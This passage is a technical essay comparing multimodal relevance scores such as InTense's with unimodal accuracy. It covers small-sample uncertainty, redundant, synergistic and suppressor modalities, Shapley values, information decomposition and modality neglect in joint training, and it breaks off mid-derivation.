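The video datasets pose different questions. CMU-MOSI and the larger CMU-MOSEI contain YouTube clips of people giving opinions, which a model must sort into positive and negative. MUStARD consists of lines from television comedies such as *Friends*, some sarcastic and some sincere. UR-FUNNY contains excerpts from TED talks, and the task is to detect humour. In an appendix, Varshneya and colleagues report these unimodal accuracies (in per cent) and relevance scores:

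| Dataset | Text accuracy | Text relevance | Audio accuracy | Audio relevance | Video accuracy | Video relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSI | 74.2 | 0.75 | 65.5 | 0.11 | 66.3 | 0.14 |
| CMU-MOSEI | 78.8 | 0.85 | 66.4 | 0.05 | 67.2 | 0.10 |
| MUStARD | 68.6 | 0.78 | 64.9 | 0.07 | 65.7 | 0.16 |
| UR-FUNNY | 58.3 | 0.77 | 57.2 | 0.15 | 57.3 | 0.07 |

Text ranks first in both relevance and unimodal accuracy on all four datasets. The full ranking of modalities is the same for both measures on three of them. On the fourth, UR-FUNNY, video is slightly more accurate than audio, but audio gets about twice as much relevance.

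The size of text's relevance score does not closely follow the size of its lead in accuracy. Text leads the next most accurate modality by 11.6 points on CMU-MOSEI, 7.9 on CMU-MOSI, 2.9 on MUStARD and 1.0 on UR-FUNNY. Its relevance scores on these datasets are 0.85, 0.75, 0.78 and 0.77. The lead is more than ten times larger on CMU-MOSEI than on UR-FUNNY, but the relevance score is only 0.08 higher. If we assume that guessing on UR-FUNNY is 50% accurate, the three modalities' separate gains over guessing add up to 22.8 points. Text contributes 8.3 of those points, or 36%, but receives 77% of the relevance.

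InTense's penalty on the summed weight norms may explain part of this gap, because such penalties tend to drop inputs that add little to the others. If words, voice and face carry largely the same information, text may need only a small advantage to get most of the weight. A score of 0.77 could then describe the trained model accurately without showing how well text predicts alone.

The sizes of the scores also depend on which of the paper's two definitions one uses. If we take square roots of the published UR-FUNNY scores and rescale them to add up to one, text's share falls from 77% to 57%. The order of the scores stays the same, so comparing order is safer than comparing sizes.

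### How much three modalities can prove

Three modalities have only six possible orders. A random ordering would put text first on all four datasets about 1.2% of the time, and would get the full order right on at least three of them about 1.6% of the time. These low percentages overstate the evidence because they treat the datasets as four independent tests, when the same research group applied the same method to the same three modalities each time and text was always the most accurate.

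A better baseline is a rule that ignores the data and always ranks text first, video second and audio third. This rule matches the order of the accuracies on all four datasets, while InTense matches it on three. We therefore can't tell from the table whether a method detects the most useful modality or favours text whatever the data. A dataset where audio or video was the best predictor would be a much harder test.

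Correlation coefficients don't help with so few points. The correlation between the accuracies and relevance scores in the table is above 0.98 on every dataset, including UR-FUNNY, where the relevance scores get the order partly wrong and differ greatly in size from the accuracies. Text is far from the other two points, which are close together, so almost any method that scores text high and the rest low would produce a similarly high correlation. With three points, a correlation must exceed 0.997 to be significant at the 5% level, and the standard formula for its confidence interval divides by zero.

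Many of the accuracy differences are also too small to rank the modalities. *MultiBench* (2021), a benchmark that collects multimodal datasets and trains standard models on them, reports UR-FUNNY accuracies of 57.2% for audio and 57.3% for video, with spreads over ten training runs of 0.9 and 0.5 points. The 0.1-point gap is well within those spreads, so the one case where InTense's scores order the modalities differently from the accuracies may be due to noise.

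The agreements call for the same caution, because a finite test set adds error that more training runs cannot remove. UR-FUNNY has 3,290 test clips, so an accuracy near 57% has a standard error of about 0.9 points. If two models make unrelated mistakes, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of 1.2 points, which is larger than text's lead. That error is smaller if the models tend to fail on the same clips, but the accuracies alone are not enough to determine how often they do.

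MUStARD is the smallest of the four datasets, with 690 clips in total according to *MultiZoo & MultiBench* (2023), a later description of the same benchmark. Testing on all 690 would give each accuracy a standard error of 1.8 points, and the actual test set is smaller, so the error is larger. Text leads by 2.9 points on MUStARD. Video leads audio by 0.8 points on each of MUStARD, CMU-MOSI and CMU-MOSEI.

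The table contains twelve pairs of modalities, three for each dataset. Only four pairs differ in accuracy by clearly more than these errors. All four compare text with audio or video and come from the two sentiment datasets, which contain the same sort of clip. The relevance scores agree with the accuracies for these four pairs. The other eight provide little evidence either way.

It is also unclear how stable the relevance scores are. Varshneya and colleagues trained their models with ten random seeds and report the spread of the joint accuracy, but the relevance scores in the table have no spreads. On CMU-MOSI, the order of video (0.14) and audio (0.11) could easily reverse between runs, or the scores could be very stable.

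### The accuracies may come from other models

All twelve unimodal accuracies in the InTense table match those in *MultiBench* to the decimal. Varshneya and colleagues don't explain the match. They followed the benchmark's data preparation, but new training runs would be unlikely to reproduce twelve averages exactly, so they probably took the figures from the benchmark. If so, the unimodal models may have had different encoders from those in InTense.

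The results on UR-FUNNY suggest that this matters. The text-only model reached 58.3% accuracy, while InTense reached 65.1% with all three modalities. If text alone could do no better than 58.3%, the other modalities and the interactions must have added nearly seven points, which is hard to reconcile with a relevance of 0.77 for text. But InTense may have learned more from the text than the benchmark's model did.

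In *Boosting Multi-modal Model Performance with Adaptive Gradient Modulation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) report results that give some support to the second explanation. They trained unimodal models on UR-FUNNY with a transformer encoder for each modality and got 63.46% for text, 59.23% for audio and 53.16% for video. Compared with the benchmark's figures, text was about five points higher, audio two points higher and video four points lower.

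With these accuracies, audio ranks above video on UR-FUNNY, as it does in InTense's relevance scores, so InTense now has the full order right. InTense itself is unchanged from the earlier comparison. The rule that always ranks video second now gets the order wrong. The relevance scores are also closer in size to each modality's share of the combined gain over guessing, which is 52% for text, 36% for audio and 12% for video, though text's relevance of 77% is still much higher than its share.

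Reported unimodal accuracies differ even more on audio-visual data. On AVE, a dataset of videos showing 28 kinds of event, Li and colleagues report accuracies of 65.00% for sound and 64.69% for picture. *Contribution-Guided Asymmetric Learning for Robust Multimodal Fusion under Imbalance and Noise* reports 62.16% and 31.40%, which makes sound about twice as accurate as picture. A relevance method that gave both modalities equal credit would therefore closely match the first paper's results but be far from the second's. On CREMA-D, a collection of clips of actors expressing emotions, both papers find that picture predicts better than sound, but by 13.3 points in one and 4.9 in the other.

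Encoders can also affect the relevance scores. The best settings listed for InTense on CMU-MOSI, MUStARD and UR-FUNNY have subnetworks that output 64, 64 and 768 numbers, and on CMU-MOSEI the largest outputs 1,024. The list doesn't label the modalities. Text would have the widest subnetwork if the settings follow the order in Varshneya and colleagues' results chart (vision, audio, text), but they may not. Their commands for running MUStARD and UR-FUNNY specify smaller subnetworks, with the third again the widest.

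If the widest subnetwork does belong to text, text's high relevance could have two causes besides the content of the words. The model may have learned more from text because it had more capacity for it, in which case the score is accurate. Or the score may be inflated, because a modality whose features vary in many directions can need a larger weight norm to have the same effect on the output. MultiBench's text models also had far more parameters than its audio and video models, so extra capacity could have raised both text's accuracy and its relevance, and produced some of the agreement between them.

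The format of the data may have a similar effect. Varshneya and colleagues suggest that text does well partly because it is supplied as word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that another model has learned from a huge body of writing. The audio data consist largely of hand-designed measurements such as pitch. Better text features would help both InTense and the unimodal models, so the agreement does not necessarily mean that words matter most in human communication.

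### Where the interactions went

The three relevance scores for each dataset add up to about one, which leaves nothing for interactions, although InTense was designed largely to score them. The paper's chart for the same four datasets includes every pair of modalities and the combination of all three, but its axis is labelled only up to 0.5, too low to fit the table's text scores of 0.75 to 0.85. The table's scores presumably come either from the simpler version of the model, which has no interaction terms, or from the full model with the interaction scores removed and the rest rescaled.

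The difference matters most for sarcasm. In the main text, Varshneya and colleagues say MUStARD is the only one of the four datasets where text is not the most important element, because detecting sarcasm takes several modalities together. The appendix reports a score of 0.78 for text on the same dataset. Both statements can be true if text has the highest score of any single modality but an interaction ranks above it in the full model. In that case, the relevance scores match unimodal accuracy only when interactions are excluded.

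The accuracy results are consistent with a role for interactions. On MUStARD, the version of the model that only adds the modalities together was 67.4% accurate, slightly below the 68.6% listed for text alone in the appendix table. The joint model with interactions reached 69.6%. These differences are small and come from a small dataset, but a user who saw only the appendix table would conclude that sarcasm is conveyed mostly by the words.

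### Comparisons with other scores

Li and colleagues report results that allow a similar comparison for other joint models. They compute an in-model accuracy for each modality by taking its Shapley-style share of the joint model's output and checking how often the top class in that share is correct. This accuracy shows what a trained joint model gets from each modality, though it isn't a relevance score.

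On UR-FUNNY, Li and colleagues' late-fusion model had in-model accuracies of 49.78% for text, 50.31% for audio and 51.53% for video. This reverses the unimodal order, but all three are so close to chance that their order means little. Their early-fusion model had 54.14% for text, 54.87% for audio and 50.86% for video. They report both in-model and unimodal accuracy for five datasets. The same modality scored highest on both measures in three of them: AVE, CMU-MOSEI and AV-MNIST, which pairs images of handwritten digits with recordings of spoken ones. Different modalities scored highest on UR-FUNNY and CREMA-D. These models had ordinary joint training, without the correction that Li and colleagues propose for modality competition, in which learning from one modality holds back learning from another.

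The contribution score in *Contribution-Guided Asymmetric Learning* is less useful as an independent test because accuracy is part of its formula. The score is the product of two quantities. One is the average rise in the log-probability of the correct answer when the modality is included. The other represents the modality's potential for improvement:

½ (1 − accuracy) + ½ (recent trend in accuracy)

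where the accuracy is a running average for that modality. Take two modalities that help the joint model equally and have stopped improving, one with an accuracy of 60% and the other with 30%. The potentials are 0.20 and 0.35, so the less accurate modality gets a score 1.75 times as high. The formula serves its purpose, which is to decide where further training would pay off. But a correlation between this score and accuracy, whether positive or negative, would partly reflect the arithmetic.

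### What a sound comparison needs

A better test would use matched encoders. For each modality, the unimodal model and the corresponding part of the joint model should have the same architecture, input features and training data, and be tuned with similar effort. Otherwise a mismatch between relevance and accuracy may only show that one text encoder is better than another. Varshneya and colleagues already trained InTense with three kinds of encoder, and its accuracy on a given dataset varied by at most 3.4 points. Comparing relevance scores with unimodal accuracies for all three would show whether they change together when the encoder changes.

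Both quantities also need several training runs and uncertainty intervals that reflect the size of the test set. For UR-FUNNY, reducing the standard error of a difference to half a percentage point would take about 20,000 test clips if the two models make unrelated mistakes, which is more than the 16,514 clips in the whole dataset. For some pairs of modalities, it would be impossible to tell which predicts better, and those pairs should count neither for nor against a relevance method.

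Two datasets in which different modalities have the highest unimodal accuracy would test a method better than ten in which text is always the most accurate. Studies should also report the fixed ranking of text, video and audio as a baseline. Including more modalities also makes the test stronger, if they are informative. Four modalities can be ranked in 24 ways, so a random ranking would be completely right only about 4% of the time.

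Tests need to report separately whether relevance scores and unimodal accuracy agree on the order of the modalities and on their relative size. For order, researchers can count the pairs of modalities that both measures clearly separate and report how many they rank the same way. For size, they can compare each modality's share of relevance with its share of the combined gain over guessing, after deciding how to treat interaction scores.

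## Which properties of the data make the two agree or disagree?

Weak encoders, small test sets and uneven training all make relevance and unimodal accuracy harder to compare, but the two can disagree even without these problems. Suppose each unimodal model makes the best possible prediction from its modality, and the joint model makes the best possible prediction from all of them. Any disagreement must then come from the data or from the definition of the relevance score. Much depends on how the modalities relate to each other among cases with the same label.

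### Modalities that are independent given the label

Two modalities are conditionally independent given the label if, once we know the label, one of them tells us nothing more about the other. Among angry clips, for example, the angriest voices would accompany the angriest words no more often than chance. Chen, Shi and colleagues relied on this assumption to combine the outputs of detectors for ordinary and thermal cameras, in *Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling* (2021). In symbols, the assumption is

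p(x₁, x₂ | y) = p(x₁ | y) p(x₂ | y)

where y is the label and x₁ and x₂ are the two inputs. By Bayes' rule, each factor p(xₘ | y) equals p(y | xₘ)/p(y) times a term that doesn't depend on the label. Multiplying both factors by p(y) gives

p(y | x₁, x₂) ∝ p(y | x₁) p(y | x₂) / p(y)

With two possible labels, this is simpler in log-odds, the logarithm of one label's probability divided by the other's:

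joint log-odds = log-odds from x₁ + log-odds from x₂ − prior log-odds

The prior log-odds are the log-odds of a guess made without any input. They are constant, and equal zero if the labels are equally common. Each further modality adds its own log-odds and subtracts the prior log-odds once more. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the ordinary camera gives a probability of 0.80 that an object is a person and the thermal camera gives 0.70. Multiplying the odds, 4 and 2.33, gives 9.33, which is a joint probability of 0.90. Averaging the probabilities would give 0.75, less than the ordinary camera gives alone, although both cameras indicate a person.

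Under this assumption, the best joint model adds up the outputs of the best unimodal models. The voice's contribution to the joint model is the same function that the best voice-only model computes, so we can reasonably expect a modality that predicts well alone to contribute a lot to the joint model.

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each modality is a single number, xₘ = aₘy + noise, where the noise is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is independent across modalities. The signal strengths are a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0.5. The best unimodal model predicts the sign of xₘ and is right with probability Φ(aₘ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so the two accuracies are 84.1% and 69.1%. The log-odds from each modality are 2aₘxₘ, so the best joint model predicts the sign of 2x₁ + x₂ and is right 86.8% of the time.

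The raw weights of 2 and 1 put the modalities in the same order as their accuracies. The proportions depend on the measure:

| Measure | First modality | Second modality | First modality's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unimodal accuracy above guessing (points) | 34.1 | 19.1 | 64% |
| Raw weight | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Shapley value of accuracy (points) | 25.9 | 10.9 | 70% |
| Weight after scaling each input to the same variance | 2.83 | 1.12 | 72% |
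| Average log-odds for the right label | 2 | 0.5 | 80% |
| Joint accuracy lost without the modality (points) | 17.7 | 2.7 | 87% |

Every row is correct and no model in the example is flawed, so the difference between a modality's 80% share of relevance and its 64% share of the unimodal gains does not indicate a mistake in the relevance method.

Even when modalities are conditionally independent given the label, relevance scores and unimodal accuracy can rank them differently. Suppose one modality always contains a faint cue that matches the label 75% of the time, while another reveals the label for certain in 45% of cases and is blank in the rest. Alone, the faint cue gives 75% accuracy and the decisive cue 72.5%. But removing the decisive cue from the best joint model changes the predicted probability by 17 points on average, compared with 14 for the faint cue. The rankings differ because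 most relevance scores based on a model's output reflect how certain a prediction is, which accuracy ignores. The decisive cue also carries more information about the label, 0.45 bits compared with 0.19 for the faint cue.

### Redundant modalities

If the second modality is an exact copy of the first, such as the same soundtrack stored twice, the two have the same unimodal accuracy, but their relevance scores can differ. A joint model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ then depends only on the sum of the weights, so weights of 4 and 0, 2 and 2, or 0 and 4 all give the same predictions. Relevance scores of 100% and 0% may be accurate for the first of these models, and 50% each may be accurate for the second.

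A penalty on the weights could settle the matter, but InTense's does not. The fusion penalty that Varshneya and colleagues derive is proportional to

(Σₘ ‖vₘ‖^q)^(2/q), with q = 2p/(p + 1)

At the usual setting of p = 1, the penalty for a total weight of 4 on two fixed, identical features is 16 however the model divides the weight. At p = 3, the penalty is still 16 if all the weight is on one copy, but only about 10.1 if it is split evenly, which would push training toward equal scores. Equal accuracies would then go with equal relevance because of the choice of p. In a full network, the subnetworks also change during training, and chance factors such as the starting weights can determine which copy gets the higher score.

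The two measures disagree more clearly when one modality is a noisy copy of the other. Let x₁ be the first modality from the worked example, and let x₂ be x₁ plus further independent noise with standard deviation 1. Alone, x₂ predicts the label correctly 76.0% of the time, but the best joint model gives it a weight of zero because it contains nothing about the label that x₁ lacks. A transcript from poor speech recognition would have this relation to a good transcript. It could predict emotion well alone and still have no effect on an ideal model that has both.

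Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) argue in *Disentangled Feature Importance* that whether the noisy copy deserves some credit depends on the purpose of the score. They analyse two common measures of a single feature's importance. One refits the model without the feature, and the other keeps the model but replaces the feature with a random draw that is plausible given all the other features. Under squared-error loss, both measure the predictive value that the feature adds beyond the others. This value is zero for each of two exact copies, even if together they hold all the predictive information. They consider such measures suitable for deciding which inputs to collect, but not for describing how correlated inputs carry a shared signal.

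Their own method converts the features into independent variables, scores those, and passes the scores back to the original features. In the linear case with normal variables, it reproduces a classical division of the variance explained by a regression. Suppose the outcome depends only on the first of two features, which have a correlation of 0.8. Used separately, the features explain 100% and 64% of what both explain together, so the second gets 39% of the total credit. Refitting without the first loses 36%, while refitting without the second loses nothing, so the second gets no credit. The classical division gives the first 68% and the second 32%.

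Redundancy also limits what any fixed ranking of features can achieve. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that a ranking cannot be faithful, stable and complete if retraining can reverse which of two features has the higher attribution, as they expect when features are strongly correlated. A ranking is faithful to a model if it places feature j above feature k whenever the model's attribution for j is higher. It is stable if it stays the same for every model the training procedure can produce, and complete if it decides every pair. Suppose one model has a higher attribution for j and another has a higher attribution for k. A complete ranking has to place one of them higher, say j. If the ranking is also stable, it places j higher for both models, so it is unfaithful to the second.

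The theorem is about single features, but its proof requires only two models with opposite attributions, so it also applies to modalities when retraining can reverse their scores. A ranking by unimodal accuracy is stable, because it doesn't involve the joint model, and complete unless there are ties. If retraining can reverse the scores, this ranking can't be faithful to every joint model, however precisely researchers measure the accuracies.

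Reversals appear to be common. In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable attributions in 68%. On one breast cancer dataset, the order of a pair of features differed between models 48% of the time, close to the theoretical maximum of 50%. To fix this, they average the attributions over many retrained models, which gives interchangeable features nearly equal scores. They report that with 25 or more models, fewer than 1% of the rankings flip. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, so a user who has deployed one model may still want that model's own scores.

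### Modalities that work only together

When the label depends purely on an interaction between modalities, unimodal accuracy can't distinguish an indispensable input from noise, even if it is measured correctly. Under the XOR rule from SynthGene-Tri, with independent markers that are each present half the time, either modality alone does no better than guessing. The two together predict perfectly, and removing either one lowers accuracy to 50%.

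The two modalities are independent of each other here, but they are not conditionally independent given the label, because the label and one modality together determine the other. The sum of the unimodal log-odds is always zero.

The accuracies can also mislead if the markers are not equally common. Suppose the first modality contains the marker half the time and the second 70% of the time. A model given only the first can predict as if the second always contained the marker, and it will be right 70% of the time. A model given only the second can do no better than 50%, because the first is equally likely to contain the marker or not. The rule is the same for both modalities, so the first modality's higher unimodal accuracy comes entirely from how often the marker appears in the second.

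An example with continuous measurements comes from Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DISCERN*, who study how medical models transfer between groups of patients. Two measurements have a correlation of +0.8 in one disease state and −0.8 in the other. Each measurement has the same bell-shaped distribution in both states, so neither says anything about the disease by itself. The best joint rule takes the sign of their product x₁x₂, and its error rate is

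arccos(0.8)/π ≈ 20.5%

compared with 50% for either measurement alone. No late-fusion rule that receives only the two unimodal probabilities can beat 50% either, because both probabilities are always one half. A late-fusion model that passes on richer features could still learn the rule.

### Modalities that remove noise from others

A modality can also help by showing what to subtract. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use an example that goes back to work by Haufe and colleagues in 2014. The first input is the label plus noise, and the second is the noise alone:

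x₁ = y + η, x₂ = η

One microphone, x₁, might pick up a speaker and the noise of the room, while another, x₂, picks up only the noise. The second input has no relation to the label y, so its unimodal accuracy is 50%. Subtracting it from the first leaves y exactly, so the perfect rule is x₁ − x₂, which gives the two inputs weights of equal size. Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor.

If the noise is normal with standard deviation 1, x₁ alone reaches 84.1% accuracy and the pair reaches 100%. How much accuracy the joint model loses without x₂ depends on the reference input that replaces it. With zeros, accuracy falls to 84.1%. With the noise from another random case, it falls to 76.0%, because the model subtracts the wrong noise, which leaves the noise in x₁ and adds more. Both drops correctly show that the model uses x₂, even though x₂ alone reaches only 50%.

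The suppressor can even get the largest raw weight. If the second microphone records the noise at half strength, the perfect rule becomes x₁ − 2x₂, so x₂, which predicts at chance, has twice the weight of x₁, which carries the signal. Scaling each input to the same variance, as InTense's normalisation does, removes the effect of the recording level. The shares are then 59% for x₁ and 41% for x₂, but they approach equality as the noise gets stronger. With noise three times as strong as the signal, x₁ alone reaches only 63.1% accuracy, and the scaled weights are 51% and 49%.

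Wilming and colleagues also work out the general case, in which the noise in the two inputs is correlated without being identical. If the correlation is c and the standard deviations are s₁ and s₂, the best weights are in the ratio

w₂ / w₁ = −c s₁ / s₂

so the suppressor gets some weight unless c is zero. They derive formulas for a series of popular attribution methods, and most give the suppressor a nonzero score. Gradients do so because the gradient of a linear model is its weights. Measures based on deleting or shuffling an input do so because the prediction error rises. One exception scores each input by its covariance with the model's output. In the simple example, the output is y, which has no covariance with η, so the suppressor scores zero. This score would agree better with unimodal accuracy, but a user would not learn from it that the model needs x₂.

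*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. Suppose a disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of a blood marker that indicates it differs by sex. A model given the patient's sex can subtract the right baseline and diagnose more accurately. A clinician who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that sex is related to the disease. A suppressor such as sex does influence the model, but whether it should count as important depends on what the explanation is for.

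The way researchers select cases can turn a suppressor into a strong predictor. In another example from Zhu and colleagues, a measurement is the sum of the disease state, a background factor such as age group, and a little noise, with state and background each coded as +1 or −1. In the general population, state and background are unrelated. The background alone then predicts the disease state with 50% accuracy, the measurement alone with about 75%, and the measurement minus the background with 97.7%. If a clinic enrolls patients so that state and background match in 90% of cases, the background alone becomes 90% accurate. In a second clinic where they match in only 10% of cases, the same rule would be 10% accurate, while the measurement minus the background would still be 97.7% accurate. Unimodal accuracy therefore depends on who is in the dataset as well as on what the modality measures.

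### Retraining on every subset

Much of what unimodal accuracy misses becomes visible if researchers also train models on combinations. For M modalities there are 2ᴹ − 1 nonempty subsets, so three modalities need seven models and ten need 1,023. The accuracies on all subsets, plus the accuracy of guessing, give the gain from adding any modality to any set of others, and the Shapley value averages these gains. For the pairs discussed so far, the results in per cent and percentage points are:

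| Data | First alone | Second alone | Both | Shapley value, first | Shapley value, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent given the label | 84.1 | 69.1 | 86.8 | 25.9 | 10.9 |
| Exact copies | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| XOR | 50 | 50 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| Label plus noise, noise | 84.1 | 50 | 100 | 42.1 | 7.9 |

The column for both modalities distinguishes cases that have the same unimodal accuracies. Two modalities that each reach 50% alone might be useless or indispensable, and two that each reach 84.1% might be copies or might add a great deal to each other.

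With only two modalities, the Shapley values always rank the modalities in the same order as the unimodal accuracies, whatever the data. The accuracy of the full pair and the accuracy of guessing each contribute the same amount to both values, so they cancel, and the difference between the Shapley values equals the difference between the unimodal accuracies. The same is true of the accuracy lost when researchers drop a modality and retrain. Agreement in order between unimodal accuracy and either score is therefore guaranteed and provides no evidence.

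With three modalities, Shapley values can rank the modalities differently from unimodal accuracy. Suppose two modalities are exact copies with an accuracy of 84.1%, and a third, independent of them given the label, has an accuracy of 81.6%. A copy and the third modality together reach 91.1%. The Shapley values are 13.0 points for each copy and 15.2 for the third modality, so the least accurate modality ranks first because the copies share credit for the same information. Interactions between modalities can also change the order. If a third modality with an accuracy of 60% joins the XOR pair, it is the only one that predicts anything alone, yet its Shapley value is 6.7 points and the others get 21.7 each.

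Bui, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Loud or Silent?*, report errors for all the nonempty subsets of three clinical modalities. The task is to estimate the ejection fraction, the percentage of blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. The inputs are an echocardiogram (an ultrasound video of the heart), an ECG and a set of laboratory values. All the data in this test are artificial, with a planted structure in which the echocardiogram is the most informative. The average errors, in percentage points of ejection fraction, were:

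| Inputs available | Average error |
|---|---|
| Echo alone | 9.7 |
| ECG alone | 12.9 |
| Labs alone | 13.4 |
| Echo with either of the others | about 8.3 |
| ECG and labs | 11.3 |
| All three | about 7.5 |

Removing echo from the full set raises the error by 3.8 points to 11.3, while removing the ECG raises it by 0.9 and removing the labs by 0.7. The inputs rank in the same order when each is used alone, but the single-input errors give little idea of how far ahead echo is. Adding labs to the ECG reduces the error by 1.6 points, but by only 0.7 when echo is also present, which suggests that echo already provides some of the information in the labs.

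Bui and colleagues don't report the error without any input, so we can't calculate exact Shapley values. We can still calculate the differences between them, because that term cancels. Echo's value is about 3 points above the ECG's and 3.4 above that of the labs, while the ECG's is only about 0.35 above that of the labs. These are averages, and the results varied between patients. Of the 225 test cases, removing echo hurt the prediction most in 125, removing the ECG in 56 and removing the labs in 44.

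The numbers in the table come from a single model with some inputs masked, although the table is laid out like a retraining study. Bui and colleagues chose masking because they want to know how a deployed model behaves when an input is missing, and they note that retraining "would answer a different question". In a single run on real hospital records, masking the echo raised their joint model's error from 10.28 points to 18.57, but a model trained on the ECG alone might do much better.

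Bai and colleagues draw the same distinction for Lluna, whose Shapley values they compute by masking a fixed model. On one task with sound, pictures and subtitles, the subtitles' average contribution was almost zero (−0.007 on a logarithmic scale), but their interactions with the other two modalities were positive, at about 0.029 each. The subtitles helped the model a little in combination, which the average alone does not show.

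*Integrated multimodal artificial intelligence framework for healthcare applications* reports Shapley values for four modalities of real clinical data and their 11 sources. It calculates these values from the test performance of models built on different sources, assuming that a model without any data would do no better than guessing. Images contributed most to diagnosing chest conditions, whereas the patient's record over time contributed most to predicting length of stay and death within 48 hours. The most valuable modality can therefore change with the label, so any comparison with relevance scores has to use the label on which the joint model was trained.

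### Intervals for Shapley values

A Shapley value computed from several fitted models is affected by errors in all of them, and an average can hide large differences between cases. Chandy and colleagues therefore replace the single number with an interval for each new case. They split the data in half and use one half to fit a predictor for every subset of modalities. For each case in the other half, they compute a Shapley value for each modality from how much it reduces the prediction loss. They then estimate how the high and low quantiles of these values vary with the inputs. Finally, they adjust the intervals using conformal inference, which sets interval widths from held-out cases, so that the intervals cover the Shapley values of new cases at close to a chosen rate.

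On images of handwritten digits cut into nine patches, each treated as a modality, the central patch had the highest average value. But when the method could choose only one patch per image, it picked a different one for a fair number of images. The researchers also applied the method to 557 people from an Alzheimer's study, predicting a score for memory and thinking from brain scans of amyloid, tau and cortical thickness. Among people without cognitive impairment, amyloid and tau contributed significantly, while the evidence for cortical thickness was weaker (p = 0.035). Among those with Alzheimer's disease, amyloid and cortical thickness contributed significantly but tau did not. These individual patterns are tentative, because with 36 such tests across subgroups, one or two would fall below the 5% level by chance even if no modality mattered. Still, they illustrate how a single accuracy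 figure for a modality can average over groups in which its value differs.

Two limits affect comparisons with relevance. First, the intervals take the fitted predictors as given, so a narrow interval doesn't mean that retraining would produce the same values. Second, for classification, the guarantee that the selected modalities perform almost as well as the best subset assumes that the modalities are nearly independent, both overall and given the label. Exact copies violate both conditions, and XOR violates independence given the label.

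### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Accuracies on all subsets show how much modalities add to each other, but redundancy and interaction can cancel out in the total. If two modalities share some information and also interact, their joint accuracy may look as though they did neither. Partial information decomposition separates the two. It divides the information that a pair of modalities carries about a target into redundant information R, unique information U₁ and U₂, and synergistic information S. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) sets out how these relate to mutual information I:

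I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁
I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂
I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

Synergy appears only in the last line, so no unimodal measurement can detect it, however good the model. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves U₁ − U₂, so ranking two modalities by the information each provides alone gives the same order as ranking them by their unique information.

These three equations have four unknowns. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives R − S, which is zero when redundancy and synergy are both absent, but also when they are equally large. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives this ambiguity as the reason for a decomposition whose parts can't be negative.

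A common definition determines synergy by comparing the real data with imaginary datasets. In these datasets, each modality has the same relationship to the target as in the real data, but the way the modalities go together may differ. The smallest amount of information the pair carries about the target in any of these datasets is what the modalities provide regardless of how they combine, so it equals R + U₁ + U₂. Synergy is the information the pair carries in the real data beyond that minimum, and the equations then give the other three parts.

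XOR gives one bit of synergy and nothing else. Two copies of a label that is equally often 0 and 1 give one bit of redundancy. In the example with the two microphones, the noise alone has no information about the label, so R and U₂ are both zero. The first microphone has about 0.49 bits of unique information, and the remaining 0.51 bits are synergy. The suppressor contributes only to the synergy, which unimodal accuracy can't measure.

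The same arithmetic describes the data if Y is the true label and the model if Y is the model's output. Amit and colleagues use it in the second way. They group a trained model's internal representations of text, images and outputs into clusters and estimate the four parts from how often the clusters occur together. On small artificial problems, including XOR and duplicated inputs, their estimates were close to the known answers. Their contribution score for a modality is its share of the unique information:

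Cᵢ = Uᵢ / (U₁ + U₂)

For four models that take text and images, text's share ranged from 48.6% to 65.2% across the reported tests. The formula for this share leaves out redundancy (R) and synergy (S), although estimating them is the framework's main attraction. A share of 55% could therefore come from a model that mostly combines text and image or from one that mostly uses them separately. For exact XOR or exact copies, both unique parts are zero, so the share is undefined. Reporting the four parts separately is more informative, and several groups have begun to do so for large models. *GeoPID* (2026) lists studies that decompose a model's decisions, follow the parts from layer to layer, or compare them across 26 models.

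## Can training make a model neglect its more accurate modality?

Yes, joint training can produce a model that gets most of its correct answers from the weaker modality, even when the other modality predicts much better. Li and colleagues found the clearest case in CREMA-D, a dataset of clips of actors expressing six emotions. A model trained on video alone was right 75.93% of the time and one trained on sound alone 62.63%, but a late-fusion model trained on both reached only 61.14%.

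| Model | Joint accuracy | Sound | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate unimodal models | – | 62.63 | 75.93 |
| Late fusion, ordinary training | 61.14 | 57.10 | 22.72 |
| Late fusion, adjusted gradients | 78.48 | 48.58 | 57.85 |
| Early fusion, ordinary training | 61.88 | 42.60 | 16.89 |
| Early fusion, adjusted gradients | 81.46 | 76.53 | 80.42 |

The last two columns show unimodal accuracy in the first row and in-model accuracy in the others. Guessing among six emotions gives about 17%, so ordinary training left video's accuracy in the joint model close to chance. "Adjusted gradients" refers to Li and colleagues' training method, which slows learning from the modality that is improving faster. With this method, the late-fusion model improved by 17 points, and video became more accurate than sound.

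The joint accuracy alone shows that ordinary training wasted information, because the model could have been right 75.93% of the time by ignoring the sound and doing what the video-only model does. The gap of almost 15 points is too large to be sampling error. The reported accuracies correspond to whole numbers of the 669 clips in the validation set, so each has a standard error below two points. But they come from a single random seed.

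### How the in-model accuracies are computed

To split the joint model's output between sound and video, Li and colleagues use a variant of the Shapley value with zeros in place of a missing modality. If φ(a, v) is the list of class scores for a clip with sound a and video v, the part credited to sound is

φᵃ = ½ [φ(a, v) − φ(0, v) + φ(a, 0)]

and the part credited to video has the same form with the roles exchanged. The usual Shapley value would also subtract the output for a clip with both modalities blank. Leaving that term out makes the two parts add up to the full output. The in-model accuracy of sound is how often the top score in φᵃ is correct.

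The zeros can distort this figure. Suppose a late-fusion model adds a score g(a) from the sound to a score h(v) from the video. The formula then gives

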